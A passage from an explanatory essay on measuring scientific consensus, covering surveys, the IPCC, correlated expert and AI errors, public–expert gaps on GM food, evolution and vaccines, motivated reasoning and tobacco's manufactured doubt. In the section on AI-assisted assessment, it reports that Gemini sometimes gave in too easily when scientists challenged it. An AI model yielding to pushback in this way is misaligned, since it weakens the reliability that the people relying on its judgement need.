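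Another explanation for treating the wrongness of slavery as settled is that no significant group still campaigns for legal slavery, so saying plainly that it is wrong offends almost nobody. In 1800, planters and merchants defended it in the British Parliament and the American Congress. By this standard, which is close to Hess and McAvoy's "politically authentic" criterion, the question was open then because slave owners were powerful.

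Judging by the strength of the arguments gives the best result for 1800. Thomas Clarkson had published his case against the slave trade in 1786, and Olaudah Equiano had described his own enslavement in 1789. Defenders of slavery relied on the supposed inferiority of Africans, for which they had no good evidence, and on profits, which gave the enslaved people no reason to accept their treatment. But many educated people in 1800 thought these arguments were good. Anyone who uses this method can make the same mistake, especially if they profit from one answer.

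Arguments therefore settle moral questions, and agreement is a check on whether people have judged those arguments well. It is a better check when it includes both the people who suffer under a practice and those who would gain from keeping it. There is such agreement today that slavery is wrong, but not about euthanasia, where patients, doctors and disabled people who know the arguments well still disagree.

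## Measuring agreement among experts

Researchers can measure how far experts agree on a question of fact by counting papers, surveying specialists, keeping a standing panel or asking a committee to write a joint assessment. These methods can produce different results for the same question because each measures something different.

### Counting papers

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published the best-known literature count, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 and recorded whether each accepted that humans are causing global warming. About 66% of the abstracts took no position, and 97% of the rest accepted that humans are causing it.

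Critics objected that only about a third of all the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming. But a paper about coral has little reason to say what is warming the sea, just as few astronomy papers say that the Earth orbits the Sun. A count of abstracts can't show whether an author doesn't mention the cause because it is obvious or because she has no view.

Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with a random sample of climate papers published since 2012. Of 2,718 relevant papers, four were sceptical. With so few sceptical papers, the level of agreement is nearly the same whether papers that state no position are counted as agreeing (99.85%) or left out, as Cook had done (99.5%).

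Literature counts also give more weight to people who publish more. A researcher with forty papers counts forty times, while a dissenter whose work every journal rejects doesn't count at all.

### Panels and assessments

The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of several dozen prominent American economists whether they agree with particular statements and how confident they are. In 2012, 81% disagreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York, and 2% agreed. A year later the panel split almost evenly, 34% to 32%, over whether a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. The panel was also asked whether the increase would be desirable overall, a mixed question that economists can't answer with expertise alone.

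Panel members answer under their own names, which lets readers see who thinks what but may discourage unpopular answers. The organisers also choose members from a few leading universities, where many economists share teachers and methods.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks hundreds of scientists to assess the literature together. They grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%). Grading evidence separately from agreement would have shown that the old peanut advice had weak evidence behind it.

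An assessment includes only what its authors are willing to endorse. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because the authors didn't think published research provided a basis for estimating them. The authors noted this omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case.

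### A ten-second survey of 20,085 scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, wanted a quick way to ask scientists directly. In 2022 he asked colleagues at Durham whether colours exist only in the mind. He expected them to agree, but according to Coda Story they argued about what the question meant.

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a June 2023 survey in which scientists rated the statement that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Thirty coordinators, mostly philosophers of science, organised invitations to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. In nearly all cases, the email came from someone at the scientist's own institution. The survey drew 6,807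 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with between 7% and 25% for several similar surveys. Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed.

Scientists' answers varied little by field. Among physicists, 93.5% agreed, slightly above the average. Location mattered more, with unusually low agreement at UNAM in Mexico and only 78% at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. The researchers suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded awkward to Spanish speakers, and that an email from a philosopher had made some people treat the question as a test of philosophical care. They asked CONICET's scientists again, this time whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed. Some of the difference could come from who replied, but the wording is the most likely explanation for most of it.

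Later respondents were also less likely to agree. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 replies, so the overall figure of 93.2% implies that only about 89% of later respondents agreed. If slower respondents are more sceptical, the two-thirds who never replied may be more sceptical still, which would make 93.2% too high, although the Argentine result suggests that it is too low.

Vickers and colleagues treat the figure as what a solid consensus looks like under this method, since some respondents will be contrarians, careless readers or people who think nothing in science is beyond doubt. Future surveys can use it as a baseline, but only if their statements are similar. When Vickers used the method in 2024 to ask astrobiologists whether life probably exists beyond Earth, 86.5% agreed, although nobody has found any. That is only seven points below the figure for the cause of COVID-19, but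 "probably" is much easier to accept than "beyond reasonable doubt".

The network has since grown to 80 institutions, including 17 in Asia and nine in Africa, with about 50,000 scientists. Linköping University (2025), a member, reported in January that the organisers were still looking for money to make the network permanent.

Critics object to giving every scientist an equal vote. In Coda Story's example, a paediatrician's answer on climate change could count as much as a meteorologist's. The philosopher James Ladyman told the magazine that science isn't "a flat structure where people vote", and that scientific institutions usually ask a subcommittee to investigate and write a report. Vickers and colleagues reply that a broad sample makes it harder to accuse them of choosing convenient experts, and that they can publish results by field.

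Other critics say that science is about truth, not majorities. Harald Wiltsche, who coordinates the survey at Linköping, answers that consensus is the best available indicator of current knowledge because it arises when many experts study a question independently and get the same result. This is a good defence of asking virologists about COVID-19, but a weaker one of asking physicists, most of whom have never studied the question and are relying on the virologists.

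### The 95% threshold

Vickers proposed a test for scientific facts in his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*. Mößner (2023) quotes the test's two conditions in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*. At least 95% of relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim "without caveats or hedging" and, if asked, to call it an "established fact". The scientific community must also contain "a substantial diversity of perspectives". Vickers argues that no consensus of this kind has ever been overturned.

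This 95% is a share of people, so it doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If 96% of experts agree because they all trust the same study, their agreement is only as reliable as that study.

At face value, the survey's 93.2% agreement means that the viral cause of COVID-19 fails the test. Excluding the physicists as irrelevant wouldn't raise the figure, since they agreed slightly more than average. The score also depends on how the researchers treat neutral votes and whether they give "strongly agree" extra weight. Vickers and colleagues now recommend comparing results with the baseline rather than using an absolute score. That is more sensible than a universal cut-off, although it gives a layperson no simple number to look for.

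Since most claims will never have their own survey, Vickers also offers a rule of thumb. If agreement is below 95%, serious debate should be easy to find in journals and at conferences. Mößner doubts that outsiders can tell which journals and conferences matter. She adds that experts of different genders or nationalities may still think alike. The rule also assumes that experts who lack good evidence will argue about it, which didn't happen with peanuts.

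### When agreement is evidence

How much a consensus shows depends on how independent the experts' judgements are. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity, each with the same typical error, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is as precise as the average from this many fully independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding a million more experts would barely raise it, because it can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. Reducing r to 0.01 would raise it to about 91 with the original 1,000 experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such ceilings "tend to be remarkably low".

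Here, r is the correlation between experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts may agree simply because they are right, as when a thousand chemists say that water contains hydrogen. Their errors become correlated when they learn from the same textbooks, analyse the same data or defer to the same senior colleague. For most real disputes, nobody can measure r directly, because that would require knowing who was wrong.

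Researchers can measure how much experts' errors overlap by using test questions with agreed answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, but the formula behind the 2.2 figure applies to any panel with correlated errors.

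Correlation makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they will all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong on about one in 66.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, approaches the problem by asking what best explains a consensus. If the best explanation is that the experts know the answer, an outsider can reasonably accept it. Miller thinks this holds when three conditions are met together:

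- The experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the same answer.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, which makes a shared bias a less likely explanation.

Human-caused warming does well on the second condition because temperature records, the physics of carbon dioxide and satellite measurements all support it. The history of continental drift shows why diversity among experts matters. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States and Britain tended to dismiss the theory, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of American geologists alone would have made the question look more settled than it was.

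Experts may also say they agree when they don't. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. Readers would have seen a consensus, but an anonymous survey of the geneticists might have revealed the dispute.

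Social pressure can greatly weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose an expert who speaks freely endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Her endorsement is nine times as likely if the claim is true. Now suppose social pressure would lead half of all experts to endorse the claim whatever they thought. A randomly chosen expert then has a 95% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 55% chance if it is false, so an endorsement is only about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is true. Dissent is still nine times as likely if the claim is false, because only experts who speak freely ever dissent.

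Some people gain attention, money or pleasure from dissenting, so dissent, like agreement, isn't always sincere. Scientists can also become famous by overturning an accepted view, which counteracts some of the pressure to conform. Anonymous surveys also help counteract it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking scientists both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe, since a large gap would be a sign that people are hiding their doubts.

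### Who counts as an expert

The result of a survey can depend on who is in it. In a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 3,146 earth scientists answered whether human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, but among climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) did. With a 95% threshold for agreement, the question would count as settled among those specialists but open among earth scientists as a whole.

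The narrower group is the better guide there because its members had studied the evidence. But specialists aren't always a neutral sample. In a 2009 survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 73% of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, while about 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists know the arguments better, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. A specialist consensus is more convincing when people would want to join the field whether or not they already believed the answer.

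Vickers and colleagues add that people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices, and that small groups can become echo chambers. The safest course is to report the result for several groups and explain any differences.

Campaigners sometimes publish lists of dissenters instead of measuring agreement. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures, including some from mathematicians and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues estimate that the world has at least 10 million scientists under a definition that broad, so the list is compatible with 99.99% agreement. It is also compatible with much less agreement, because most scientists never received an invitation to sign. Estimating the share of scientists who dissent requires a representative sample.

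### Judging experts from outside

Laypeople often have to decide which expert to believe when no survey exists. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), suggests examining five things: how well each expert argues and answers objections, whether other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He warns against simply counting supporters, because followers who repeat whatever a guru tells them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many of them there are.

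Track records are especially useful because outsiders can sometimes check them. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. This check works less well for a forecast about the year 2100.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with a basic education and internet access can assess scientific testimony. She suggests checking whether people have done research in the relevant field, whether they have conflicts of interest or a history of deception, and whether they submit their work to peer review and respond to criticism. Someone who keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it should lose credibility. The layperson should then find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

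These checks are good at identifying unqualified or dishonest experts, but they would not have revealed the problem with the peanut advice, because the paediatricians who gave it were qualified and sincere. A parent would also have had to ask which studies supported the advice.

### Measuring consensus with language models

Language models can read far more papers than Cook's volunteers could. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested the models on the open question of why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. They selected about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and had a model score each paper's support for nine possible mechanisms. The scores showed support shifting from one early explanation to several rivals after physicists discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, which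 fits specialists' understanding of the field's history.

In tests on 50 papers, rewording the instructions made little difference to the scores. Changing the model made a bigger difference, even though all the models came from OpenAI. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so a survey of physicists would be a stronger check. Agreement between models isn't a substitute for a survey because it may come partly from biases in their shared training data, as *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) warns.

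In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared AI verdicts with the records of specialists who maintain scientific databases. On 406 claims in molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the specialists 60.3% of the time after reading one abstract the specialists had used as a reference. With five abstracts from a search engine, it matched them 52.2% of the time, and it often treated a lack of support in those abstracts as evidence against the claim. A system that kept searching and recorded what it found agreed with the specialists on about 80% of these claims but only 52% of claims about atomic nuclei. Newer models may score higher, but a few search results are a poor basis for saying what a whole field thinks.

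Using models to simulate the experts themselves is riskier. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared human groups discussing a logic puzzle with groups of AI agents that started from the same answers. In the most closely matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

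Models can also help real experts write an assessment. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used Google's Gemini to write a report on the disputed question of whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. They spent about 46 hours in total and estimated that the work would normally take 100 to 200. The scientists contributed 58% of the final content, and they had to correct for the assistant's missed caveats and its tendency to sometimes give in too easily when challenged. The assistant also wrote the first outline and drafts, which could have made the scientists' errors more alike. They could reduce that risk by writing down their own conclusions before reading the draft.

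## Why the public and the experts disagree

Experts can agree on an answer that much of the public rejects, and the reasons differ from one question to the next.

### Four gaps

In 2014 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society for scientists in all fields. Pew's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey* reports that the two groups differed on all 13 issues compared, and most on the safety of genetically modified (GM) food. The table shows four of the issues.

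| Statement | Public agreeing | Scientists agreeing | Gap in points | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 37% | 88% | 51 | Factual |
| Humans have evolved over time | 65% | 98% | 33 | Factual |
| The country should build more nuclear plants | 45% | 65% | 20 | Mixed |
| Childhood vaccination should be compulsory | 68% | 86% | 18 | Mixed |

If GM food is safe, the people who call it unsafe are wrong about a fact. But someone may oppose new nuclear plants or compulsory vaccination and still have the facts right, because those questions also depend on values. AAAS members aren't specialists in all four subjects, so formal assessments are a better guide to the evidence than their opinions.

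A committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and reported in 2016 that it had found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no difference attributable to GM food. Public doubt is less firm than the 51-point gap suggests. When Pew offered "don't know enough" as an answer in a 2019–20 survey, 33% of Americans chose it, 38% said GM food was unsafe and 27% said it was safe. In 2014, only 6% said neither "safe" nor "unsafe", so many of the 57% who called it unsafe may have had no firm opinion.

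The evidence that humans share ancestors with other animals comes from fossils, anatomy and DNA. Humans and chimpanzees, for example, carry the same disabled gene for making vitamin C. The US National Academy of Sciences says there is no longer any scientific controversy over whether evolution has occurred. Even so, 37% of Americans told Gallup in 2024 that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Here too, the results depend on how the question is worded. In 2018 Pew asked some people whether humans had evolved, and only afterwards whether God had played a part, and 31% said humans had always existed in their present form. Only 18% said so when Pew included evolution guided by God among the initial answers. Some people apparently rejected evolution in the first version because they thought accepting it meant denying God a role.

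The gap between public and expert opinion on nuclear power has narrowed. The share of Americans who favor more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, according to Pew. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in 2021 that nuclear power did no more harm to health or the environment than other energy sources the EU already classed as sustainable. Germany closed its last reactors two years later. A country can accept such a finding and still decide against nuclear power, as the earlier breakdown of the nuclear question showed.

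Vaccines show most clearly why the factual and mixed parts of a question need separate polls. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found no increase in autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. That evidence still stands, although US health officials changed their public statements about vaccines and autism in 2025. In both 2019 and 2023, Pew found that 88% of Americans thought the MMR vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Over the same period, support for requiring vaccination to attend public school fell from 82% to 70%. Most people who changed their minds about the requirement therefore kept the same view of the vaccine.

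### Identity-protective cognition

These explanations don't account for why Americans divide by party on a few factual questions, such as climate change, or why the best-informed people on each side are often the furthest apart. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues attribute this to identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion fits the beliefs of their group.

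The process starts when a factual claim becomes a sign of group membership. Consider a farmer whose friends and customers all think climate change is a hoax. His opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does him almost no harm, but disagreeing with his neighbours could lose him friends and customers. So he has a reason to find evidence against climate change convincing and to look for flaws in the rest, though he needn't be aware of doing so. If he is good with numbers, he will find more flaws. Each person who reasons this way may be better off, but the country takes longer to agree on facts it needs.

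Kahan and colleagues stress that this is rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance. On most subjects, people who understand science better hold more accurate beliefs.

To test the theory, they gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream, with numbers that Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, also used:

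| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. People who used it did worse, but participants had to work out the two percentages to see this. Someone who only noticed that 223 is the largest number might conclude that the cream works.

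Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities, with columns for cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of the people in each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, people with higher numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, whatever their politics. About 75% of the most numerate tenth got that question right, but only 57% got the gun control question right. On gun control, numeracy helped liberal Democrats a lot when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when the data showed that it increased crime. It didn't clearly help either group when the correct answer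 was unwelcome.

The researchers then estimated how much more likely people were to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. The increase was 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy. If that difference is real, teaching people more maths could leave them more divided over political questions.

The difference was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as four. The estimate used data from the whole sample, but the claim depends most on the most numerate tenth, about 111 of the 1,111 people. Dividing them among four versions of the problem and two political camps left only about 14 in each combination.

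### Replications

Later studies have mostly replicated the political bias, but not the extra bias among numerate people. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a replication with methods registered in advance. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a 2022 paper that Persson co-wrote, says the replication found no evidence that numeracy made the bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, classify the same replication as mixed. They list one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among earlier replication attempts.

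Kahan's side argued that some of these attempts used small samples that didn't represent the public. After one early failure, a post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), examined whether the study was a convincing replication. To meet the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues ran their own test on 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, illegal immigration and taxes.

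People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, politics made less difference among more numerate people. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with about two points for the rest, although the contrast between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

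This is much better evidence than the original experiment, and it rules out the most pessimistic conclusion. People who reason well are generally more accurate, even about politics. Identity still seems to affect how people read evidence, but less than the 2017 figures suggested.

There may be exceptions. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, asked people in Austria, Germany and the UK to judge whether news items were true. Overall, people with higher cognitive ability were neither more nor less biased towards their own opinions. But on a group of items about science and public health, more educated people were more biased, apparently because they held stronger opinions on those subjects.

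### Identity or prior belief

There is also a simpler explanation for the original result. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the facts as well as belonging to different groups, and that those beliefs can affect reasoning without any wish to protect a group.

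Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study whose result is twice as likely if bans increase crime as if they reduce it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the first person should drop to 67% and the second to 11%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they are still 56 points apart.

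Kahan's participants only had to say what the table showed, so their earlier beliefs shouldn't have changed the answer. But people often stop at a first guess that seems plausible, whereas someone who reaches a conclusion she already thinks is false has good reason to check her working. If she is numerate, she is more likely to find the mistake. This difference in checking would produce the same pattern as identity-protective cognition.

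In three studies that accounted for people's prior beliefs, Tappin and colleagues found that political identity still had its own effect, but reasoning ability didn't increase it. Ability did fairly consistently increase the effect of prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer, who tested 1,000 adults, likewise found the numeracy effect when they grouped people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they grouped them by politics. Stagnaro and colleagues found that identity affected accuracy by about eight percentage points and prior beliefs by about six, and that numeracy increased neither effect.

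The 2017 experiment offers weak evidence of the same thing. People with average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected such bans to fail.

In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan replies that if only prior beliefs mattered, people wouldn't divide along party lines over a new issue on which they had no beliefs yet, whereas his theory predicts that they would. Prior beliefs can also come from a person's group. If a Democrat thinks gun bans work because people she trusts told her so, statistical controls for her beliefs remove part of her group's influence. The two explanations are hard to separate in a single experiment.

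Some of the bias depends on how hard the problem is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues used a political table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025). Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that showing the data on number lines improved accuracy by 75% compared with a table, whether or not the subject was political. People seem to rely on what they already believe when the answer takes effort to work out, so a speaker who knows the result should state it rather than leave the audience to calculate it.

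### Other explanations

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, compared several explanations for this disagreement using 17 statements about science, in two American samples of 691 and 1,018 people. They chose subjects that people in a pilot survey had thought politically divisive, but Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers on nearly all of them. Climate change was the clearest exception. The most consistent predictor of accepting the scientific view was basic scientific knowledge, such as knowing that antibiotics don't kill viruses.

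A correlation like this can't prove that ignorance causes doubt, since people who like science probably learn more of it. But some experimental evidence suggests that it does. In a 2019 study by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students who spent five weeks learning how genetic modification works became more positive about GM food and more willing to eat it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in the same year that the strongest opponents of GM food scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. Because they think they already understand the subject, they are unlikely to try to learn more about it.

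A general loss of trust in scientists is a weaker explanation. A 68-country survey by Cologna (2025) found that people in most countries trust scientists. In Pew's 2014 survey, 79% of Americans said science had made life easier for most people, but 67% thought scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. People can respect scientists in general and still doubt that they know the answer to a particular question. The reasonable response to that doubt is to show what the scientists have studied.

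Some people object to GM food mainly on moral grounds rather than over safety. In a 2016 survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 64% of Americans opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents said it should be banned however large the benefits and small the risks. This group also tended to feel more disgust at the thought of eating it. If a survey offers no better way to object, someone who regards genetic modification as a violation of nature might tell the pollster that GM food is unsafe. More safety studies won't change her mind, because her objection is moral and needs a moral argument. That objection has no bearing on whether the food causes disease.

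Religion matters most in the disagreement over evolution, as Pew's experiment with wording suggests, but it explains little of the disagreement over nuclear power. Signals from political leaders more likely explain the recent change in opinion on vaccines. Among Republicans, support for school vaccination requirements fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while among Democrats it stayed at about 85%. Both groups had access to the same medical evidence. Republican politicians spent much of that period opposing COVID-19 mandates, which is consistent with party cues causing the drop, though people's own experience of the mandates could have had the same effect. Industry campaigns have also encouraged doubt on some subjects, particularly climate change.

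No single explanation covers all four gaps. GM food has the largest gap in the table, but the parties differ little on it, so party loyalty can't be the main cause there.

### Telling people that experts agree

Many people don't know how far experts agree. In 2014, 52% of Americans told Pew that scientists were divided over whether the universe began with the Big Bang. 57% said scientists generally agreed that humans were causing global warming, and 66% said scientists generally agreed that humans had evolved. Researchers have therefore tested whether telling people about the consensus changes their minds.

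Telling people that experts agree raises their estimate of that agreement more than their own belief in the claim. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a person in the middle of the group would move to about the 71st percentile in estimated agreement but only the 55th in belief. The effects were similar for climate change and GM food, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

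In a 2024 study, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested climate messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Participants' estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate, by 0.47 standard deviations. Belief in climate change rose by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and support for public action didn't directly increase. The messages worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people who trusted climate scientists less, partly because these groups had underestimated the consensus by more. If identity-protective cognition were very strong, these groups should have resisted the messages.

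The effects on belief are small partly because most of these studies measure opinions minutes after people read one or two sentences. In a Czech experiment, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) followed people for nine months and recorded whether they got vaccinated against COVID-19. Participants thought that only about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when around 90% did. Telling them the true figure increased vaccination by about four percentage points. That is a large effect for one sentence, though it would not have closed any of the gaps in Pew's survey.

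Consensus messages are also only as reliable as the consensus they report. A message telling parents how widely doctors accepted the old peanut advice would have harmed children.

### What public disagreement can and can't show

If party loyalty, disgust or lack of information can all produce disagreement about a fact, then the disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether the evidence is divided. For example, a teacher can't conclude that the evidence on whether humans are warming the planet is divided just because Democrats and Republicans disagree about it.

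The public can also be wrong about a question that doesn't divide the parties. Americans of both parties held similar views on GM food, and in 2014 most of them were wrong about its safety.

One way to find the source of a public dispute is to check whether specialists divide in the same way as the public. If economists who accept the same studies still disagree about the minimum wage, the dispute probably involves the evidence or values that the evidence can't settle. If the public is divided by party but specialists of different political views agree, the cause of the public dispute probably lies outside the evidence. This check is less useful in fields where almost all specialists share one political outlook.

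Classifying a fact as settled doesn't entitle experts to decide what should follow from it. Kahan and colleagues oppose handing policy decisions to regulators who are insulated from politics, because they think ordinary people use science well when it hasn't become a symbol of group loyalty. Similarly, the National Academies committee recognised that technical evidence alone couldn't decide whether to require labels on GM food. It didn't think that safety justified compulsory labels, but it recognised that people might want them for other reasons. The United States has required labels on many such foods since 2022.

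People who are wrong about a fact still deserve an answer, since they have to live under the policies based on it. A parent who asks whether a vaccine causes autism should hear what researchers compared and what they found. This takes a few sentences and doesn't require pretending that the evidence is balanced. If she is told only that the question is settled, she has no way to check, and she may reasonably want to.

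Public objections are also sometimes correct. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne later described how they had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium, but the Cumbrian hills have peaty soils that don't. The scientists also ignored much of what local farmers told them about how the sheep grazed. Officials lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

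## Telling manufactured doubt from genuine dissent

Manufactured doubt is disagreement that people produce or amplify to delay a conclusion rather than to test it. Tobacco is the best-documented case because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal papers public.

### The tobacco campaign

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* told a huge audience about the growing evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. The next year, doctors in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the heads of the tobacco companies then hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and, in December 1953, agreed to fight the science with science of their own. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced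 them that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The committee was a new body that would fund studies of smoking and health. The companies wrote that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer and "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes, but they didn't say that the mouse experiments were wrong. They promised to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge of the research. They didn't mention that Hill and Knowlton would run the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records.

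Some doubt that smoking causes lung cancer was defensible in January 1954. Most of the human evidence came from asking people who already had lung cancer how much they had smoked, and careful scientists still wanted studies that followed healthy smokers over time. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, researchers had done those studies. Tobacco companies kept disputing the link, although their own research had already found health risks.

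SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, whose author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way of "establishing a controversy". In a 1972 memo, also quoted by SourceWatch, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

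In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It also funded scientists. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses internal documents to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose projects. Some of the funded work was good. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding helped the companies because it gave people something else to blame.

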